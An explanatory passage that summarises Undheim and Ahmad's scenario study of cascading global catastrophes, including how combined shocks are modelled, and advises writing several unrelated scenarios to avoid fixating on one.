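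Undheim and Ahmad's *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* quantifies combined shocks using five stories set between 2025 and 2075, about climate disaster, world war, runaway AI, engineered organisms, and a technological boom that ends in collapse. Undheim and Ahmad translate each story into paths for 19 indicators, such as GDP growth and trade. A large shock changes an indicator's annual growth rate by 50% and a medium one by 30%. In most cases growth slows but does not turn negative.

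In these projections, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years. If several strike in quick succession around the middle of the period, the world shows no visible recovery in that time. If interaction between the shocks adds a modest extra effect, three to five catastrophes together put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

That last result depends heavily on how the shocks combine, and there is little historical evidence about this. In the standard example, suppose two shocks each halve the speed of AI progress and never end. If their effects multiply, progress runs at a quarter of normal speed and the milestone arrives in year 20. If the reductions add, progress stops and the milestone never arrives. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that their projections are uncertain and that their economic model is simplified.

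Readers may also give such detailed stories too much weight. The forum timeline is presented only as a semi-plausible alternative to AI 2027, not as the most likely future. Its large war of 2026 is in Taiwan, and it never mentions the Gulf, where a war disrupted energy and helium supplies that year.

One safeguard against fixating on a single scenario is to write several unrelated ones that end in the same loss. For example, a planner who has worked through how a worldwide ban or a long halt in chip production could each cause a five-year delay is less likely to prepare only for an invasion of Taiwan.
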